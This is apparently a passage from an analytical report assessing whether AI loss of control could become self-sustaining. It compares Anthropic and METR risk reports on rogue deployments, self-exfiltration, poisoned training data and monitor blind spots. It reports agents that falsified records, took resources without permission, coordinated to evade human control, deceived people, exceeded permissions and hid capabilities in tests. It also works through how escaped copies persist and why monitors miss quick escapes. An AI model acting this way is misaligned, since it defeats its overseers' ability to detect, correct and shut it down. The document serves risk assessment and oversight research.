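| 3 | Several incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Fundamental failure of control, with corrections ineffective and harm at scale |

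The July incident is hard to assign to a level. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1. But the agents showed three indicators in one case, by falsifying records, taking resources without permission and coordinating to evade human control, and they harmed another company. Those are features of level 4, although such incidents were not widespread in real use.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven indicators have already appeared somewhere. Seeing one again is therefore weak evidence that a threshold is close. Level 5 can be recognised only after corrections have stopped working, when the threshold has already been crossed. The lower levels mostly track how common and serious incidents are, and incidents may rise only because more agents are escaping, not because the escaped agents are closer to sustaining themselves.

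A better sign of an approaching threshold would be small outbreaks taking longer to die out. In the earlier copying example, the threshold was an average life of five days. If copies last two days on average, their number halves in just over two days. If they last four days, halving takes two weeks, and at 4.8 days it takes nearly 12 weeks. This slowdown is visible while every outbreak is still being eliminated. Developers could look for it by releasing test agents in a closed network every few months and timing their removal.

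A single large break-in could push a population past the threshold with no slowdown beforehand for this measure to detect, just as one storm can push a lake past its threshold. The measure would be useful if loss of control emerges gradually, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect, but they acknowledge that there is not yet hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control.

### Acting on day 30 or day 90

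Suppose 25 copies escape and their number grows by 3.3 per cent a day under ordinary defences, as in the earlier example where copies lasted six days. A special team can find and remove ten copies a day beyond those the ordinary defences remove.

| Team starts | Copies by then | Teams working | Time to clear | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 68 | 1 | 8 days | 8 team-days |
| Day 60 | 185 | 1 | 29 days | 29 team-days |
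| Day 90 | 502 | 1 | Never | No limit |
| Day 90 | 502 | 3 | 24 days | 73 team-days |

The turning point is 300 copies, which the population reaches around day 75. Above that, it adds more than ten copies a day, which is too many for a single team to keep up with. A response that would have worked on day 60 now fails because there are more copies, although the individual copies haven't changed.

On day 30 the evidence would probably be less clear, so some alarms would be false. If checking a false alarm takes as much work as clearing a real outbreak, acting early still takes less work than waiting until day 90, even when eight out of nine alarms are false. This comparison leaves out any damage the copies do in the extra two months and the resources needed to watch for them. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the models it monitors.

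The table understates the difficulty of removing the last few copies, which would be harder to find than the first. If the team missed just one, that copy's descendants would have a one in six chance of avoiding extinction. If they survived, they would typically number 68 again after about ten weeks, so the team would need to keep searching for at least that long after it thought it had finished.

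## Comparing the verdicts of published threat analyses

To judge these feedbacks, assessors can draw on published threat analyses, in which companies and outside researchers set out how a particular harm could come about and how likely its steps are. Some verdicts are compatible even though they seem to conflict. For example, METR found that agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started a rogue deployment in early 2026, yet in October it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low. Both can be true because a rogue deployment may not last, and may not cause a catastrophe even if it does.

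The table sorts the verdicts by feedback. Anthropic's come from its February 2026 risk report, specifically the parts on how its model Claude Opus 4.6 might cause a catastrophe. METR's come from the June 2026 progress report on its study of agents inside four AI companies. The last column adds one other analysis for each feedback. For oversight, this is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Casper and Mindermann led the writing for its more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

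"Doubtful" means that an analysis expected the models of its time to struggle, or not to try, but did not rule the feedback out. "Not assessed" means only that the analysis gives no verdict.

| Feedback | Anthropic, February 2026 | METR, February–March 2026 | Another analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents pay for their own compute | Doubtful | Not assessed | Plausible with more capable models (METR, 2024) |
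| Agents copy themselves out of the company | Doubtful | Not assessed | Some of the necessary skills present (*RepliBench*, 2025) |
| Agents start a hidden deployment inside the company | Doubtful | Plausible now, if minimal | Probable by February 2027 (Cotra, 2026) |
| Hidden agents survive a determined shutdown | Not assessed | Plausible with more capable models | Weak evidence of self-preservation (Uuk and colleagues, 2026) |
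| Agents corrupt oversight | Doubtful | Doubtful | Plausible now (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) |
| Models pass unwanted aims to their successors | Doubtful | Not assessed | Plausible with more capable models (Apollo Research, 2026) |
| People depend on AI too much to switch it off | Not assessed | Not assessed | Plausible with more capable models (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) |

None of these analyses describes any of the feedbacks as implausible. This is only a limited reason for alarm, because careful analysts rarely rule out what future models might do. Still, nobody can cite these analyses to show that a loss of control could never sustain itself.

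The disagreement over oversight is mostly about what counts as corrupting it. Casper and Mindermann report that AI behaviour that undermines control is already a major problem for safety testing. For example, a model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. METR's verdict was about disabling or fooling the software that monitors agents at work. A model may be unable to do that even if it behaves differently in tests.

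The Singapore Consensus sets research priorities and doesn't estimate how likely each feedback is. It complements the International AI Safety Report, whose 2025 definition of loss of control already assumes that the loss persists. The Consensus addresses persistence most clearly when it says that the risks of open-weight models spread "internationally and irreversibly" once developers release the weights. It also warns that when companies hand oversight to AI systems, people may struggle to check that oversight.

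### Starting a hidden deployment and keeping it going

The verdicts on hidden deployments matter most, because agents inside a company don't have to earn money or find machines to run on. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. It found that agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. The agents were much worse at making strategic judgements, staying hidden and anticipating an opponent.

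This mix of skills fits METR's conclusion, because starting a minimal rogue deployment is largely a technical task, while hiding a sizeable one from investigators or protecting it from a high-priority shutdown requires the skills the agents lacked.

Anthropic was more doubtful that Claude Opus 4.6 would start a rogue deployment, partly because it defined the term differently. Its February report counts only deployments that last at least a few days, and treats shorter ones as a form of sabotage. Many of the minimal deployments METR had in mind might not have qualified.

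The two also looked for different motives. Anthropic looked for misaligned goals that would lead the model to seek power, and found none. METR also knew of no such power-seeking outside artificial scenarios, but it saw agents routinely deceive people or exceed their permissions to get through hard tasks. The July break-in supports METR's broader view of motives, since those agents were mainly trying to pass a test. Anthropic's narrower question is more relevant to whether a deployment would last, because an agent that breaks rules to finish a task has little reason to stay hidden afterwards unless the task never ends.

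The same incident was an early test of METR's finding. Agents took control of OpenAI's software repository less than six weeks after METR published its full report on May 19. The agents did not stay hidden for long once OpenAI investigated seriously, and nobody has reported that any kept running after the shutdown.

Both halves of the finding therefore held up, but the second offers limited reassurance because it covers only agents that people are actively trying to find. It puts no limit on how long agents can last while a company sees no reason to act, as when OpenAI's staff let the run continue in June.

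Anthropic's report argues that a long-running rogue agent would have to evade both today's safeguards and ones that nobody has planned yet. This would make removal easier over time, and OpenAI's new monitoring is an example of an added safeguard. But AI models improve as well, so a hidden group that recruited newer ones could keep pace. The report doesn't estimate whether the safeguards or the models would improve faster.

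### What Anthropic means by low risk

Anthropic's overall ratings cover how much catastrophic harm to expect, not whether a feedback could run. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models in summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". The report described nine pathways by which a model's sabotage could contribute to a later catastrophe. Four of the pathways are a model copying its weights out and operating independently, keeping a hidden deployment running, poisoning its successors' training data, and planting security flaws for later models to use.

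Anthropic has kept all four in its later reports. The one from February 2026 rates the strength of each reason for expecting little harm from Claude Opus 4.6:

| Pathway | The model probably wouldn't try | People or software would notice | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws planted for later models | Moderate | Moderate | Ordinary security tools: moderate |
| Poisoned training data | Strong | Moderate | Better checks on future models: weak |
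| Weights copied out, then independent operation | Moderate | Moderate | Limited harm if it worked: moderate. Security on the weights: weak. Trouble funding itself: weak |
| Lasting hidden deployment | Moderate | Weak | None listed |

Anthropic's case against the threat of a lasting hidden deployment rests mainly on the model's inclinations. It rated its monitoring of agents and of computing use as weak protection, partly because "even one successful launch could have serious consequences". The model's inclinations are also the strongest reason to discount the threat of poisoned training data, although Anthropic expected that data subtle enough to escape notice would have difficulty influencing a model also trained on ordinary data. Neither argument would apply to a later model with different inclinations.

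Anthropic's view of whether an escaped model could fund itself is closer to the evidence from the business trials. It thought that sustaining an independent operation undetected was probably near or beyond the limits of Claude Opus 4.6's abilities, and that an escaped model might well run out of money or fail because of technical errors even if nobody tried to stop it. But Anthropic found this only weakly reassuring, and warned that criminals could steal the weights from wherever the model had put them. Somebody else could therefore use the weights even if the escaped model failed to sustain itself.

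The same report argues that catching a model trying to escape might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would add. The argument is reasonable if the escaped copy would soon run out of money and the attempt would lead the company to fix its defences. It fails if the copies have a reproduction number above 1, because the damage from the escape then keeps growing while the benefit of the warning stays the same.

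A feedback can get a low risk rating even if it would be hard to stop. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critical newsletter post on the August 2026 edition of that report, Anthropic breaks risk into the chance that a kind of misbehaviour occurs, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that people would fail to prevent. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to escape, and a 50 per cent chance of lasting if it tries. Another has a 10 per cent chance of trying and a 0.5 per cent chance of lasting. Each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a lasting escape, so they would get the same rating. But a later model that was as likely to try as the second and as likely to last as the first would have a 5 per cent chance of a lasting escape, a hundred times higher.

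### Would somebody notice?

In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still judges that its models are unlikely to have a strong ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. It also judges that people would probably prevent catastrophic harm from irreversible threats. Mowshowitz identifies escape and lasting hidden deployments as the most likely of these threats.

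Part of the argument is that a model would have to misbehave many times to do serious damage, so somebody would catch it at least once. If monitors have an independent 5 per cent chance of catching each suspicious action, they have a 92 per cent chance of catching a plan that needs 50 of them, but only a 14 per cent chance of catching one that needs three. The argument is therefore much better at ruling out a long campaign of sabotage than a quick escape.

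Mowshowitz objects that monitors can also miss the same thing every time. Models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one of Anthropic's evaluations, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed none of this until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records. If there had been even a 1 in 10,000 independent chance of noticing each time, somebody would almost certainly have noticed. The monitoring must have had a blind spot, where repeating an action doesn't make anyone more likely to see it.

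This doesn't show that an escaped model would go unnoticed, since a misconfigured test is a different problem from a model trying to hide. Mowshowitz thinks the models probably lack strong covert abilities for now. But he isn't convinced that Anthropic can reliably stop future models from copying themselves out, and he sees no reason to assume that the harm would be limited if Model 2, Anthropic's strongest internal model that summer, escaped. The second doubt is justified because the harm an escaped model could do depends on how long it would last, while the report's case for little harm depends more on preventing the escape.

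### Who checked, and what they could see

Companies write risk reports about their own products, so much of the reports' credibility depends on outside reviewers. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, with very different access each time.

| Verdict | Who reached it | What METR could see |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low (October 2025) | Anthropic, and METR agreed | The unredacted report, an internal review, and staff's answers to questions |
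| Agents could start a minimal rogue deployment but not protect a large one (May 2026) | METR | The best internal models at four companies, and private information about their use |
| Misalignment risk is low (August 2026) | Anthropic, and METR agreed in October with strong reservations | Anthropic's internal version of the report |
| Risk from automated research is low (August 2026) | Anthropic, and METR agreed in November | Extensive private data, most of the key parts of which METR could not publish |

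METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that each of the nine pathways contributed little risk. The reviewers disagreed with Anthropic mainly about hidden reasoning. They thought that Claude Opus 4 could in theory do a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that it never wrote down and that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. They also disputed Anthropic's view that a model would gain little by pretending to be less capable, arguing that it might be waiting for a better opportunity.

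A year later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed more reluctantly in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version suggested to them that the monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

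Verdicts that rely on a model's limited capabilities are hard to confirm. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the main models in the August report, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that they were too easy to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on other evidence such as the trend across earlier models. This evidence is a reasonable basis for a best guess, but it is much weaker than observing a model fail.

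Anthropic had the right to veto the October review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But a veto generally makes published agreement less informative. If half of all reviews were unfavourable and companies blocked 80 per cent of those, 83 per cent of the published reviews would be favourable. The October review is better evidence than that example suggests, because Anthropic allowed strong criticism to be published.

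METR saw far more evidence for its November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). However, METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check most of the reasons for them.

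### The missing measurement

METR's statement about high-priority shutdowns is the only entry in the first table that directly addresses whether agents could outlast people trying to remove them. The statement is a judgement, since the evidence METR lists includes benchmarks, companies' accounts of past incidents and an exercise in fooling monitors, but no trial in which staff tried to remove agents that resisted.

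The other analyses do not answer whether AI loss of control could become self-sustaining. *RepliBench* measures separate skills, and Apollo's map assumes a capable model that schemes. METR's 2024 study estimates what agents could earn. Vermeer's study for RAND considers how to fight a worldwide rogue AI but does not measure how one would respond, and the Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels track incidents.

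Company safety frameworks that set thresholds by what a model can do have a similar limitation. Anthropic's framework includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, even though the risk of catastrophe was low. Crossing it would suggest that the company could hand over more of its work to AI, which matters for dependence and for the supply of new agents, but it would be little evidence of whether people could take the work back.

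A company could fill part of the gap with removal drills, in which one team runs agents instructed to stay hidden and another tries to find and stop them. A few successful removals wouldn't show that removal is reliable. Even if one removal in four failed on average, ten drills in a row would all succeed about 6 per cent of the time. The drills would also test only whether agents can stay hidden, so the company would need separate evidence on whether they would try to without being instructed.

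### How to use an old verdict

A verdict's age should be measured from the date of its evidence, not its publication date. Anthropic's August report covers the situation on July 15, so its evidence was 97 days old when METR's review of the misalignment section appeared and 143 days old on December 5. By then Anthropic had released newer models.

A result can reverse within a few months. Success in Palisade's copying test rose from 6 to 81 per cent between two Claude models released nine months apart. The 2025 pilot report relied partly on Claude Opus 4 being unreliable at complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. By the following June, METR was asking whether Claude Mythos 5 could automate projects lasting weeks.

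Findings that models can do something usually stay valid longer than findings that they can't, because later models tend to keep an ability, though better defences may make it less useful. Assessors should recheck a finding based on lack of ability whenever a stronger model appears, and one based on inclination after any major change in training, even if the new model is no more capable. Findings based on outside conditions, such as agents having to pay for compute, can stay valid longer, but assessors should check that prices and security haven't changed.

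The pilot report usefully specified which later models its conclusions would cover, and METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.1 was one of them. An assessor should look for a similar statement in any analysis. The statement should also cover models that a company uses only internally, since neither Model 2 nor the research model behind most of the July attack was meant for release. Assessments tied to one model's public release could miss such models, and METR favours periodic assessments of whole companies instead.

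In early 2026, METR found that agents could start a small hidden deployment but couldn't keep a large one running. An assessor reading this in December should still accept that agents can start a small one. But the finding about large deployments was about nine months old by then, and METR had expected it to weaken within months. Without a newer test, the assessor should treat whether agents can keep a large deployment running as an open question.
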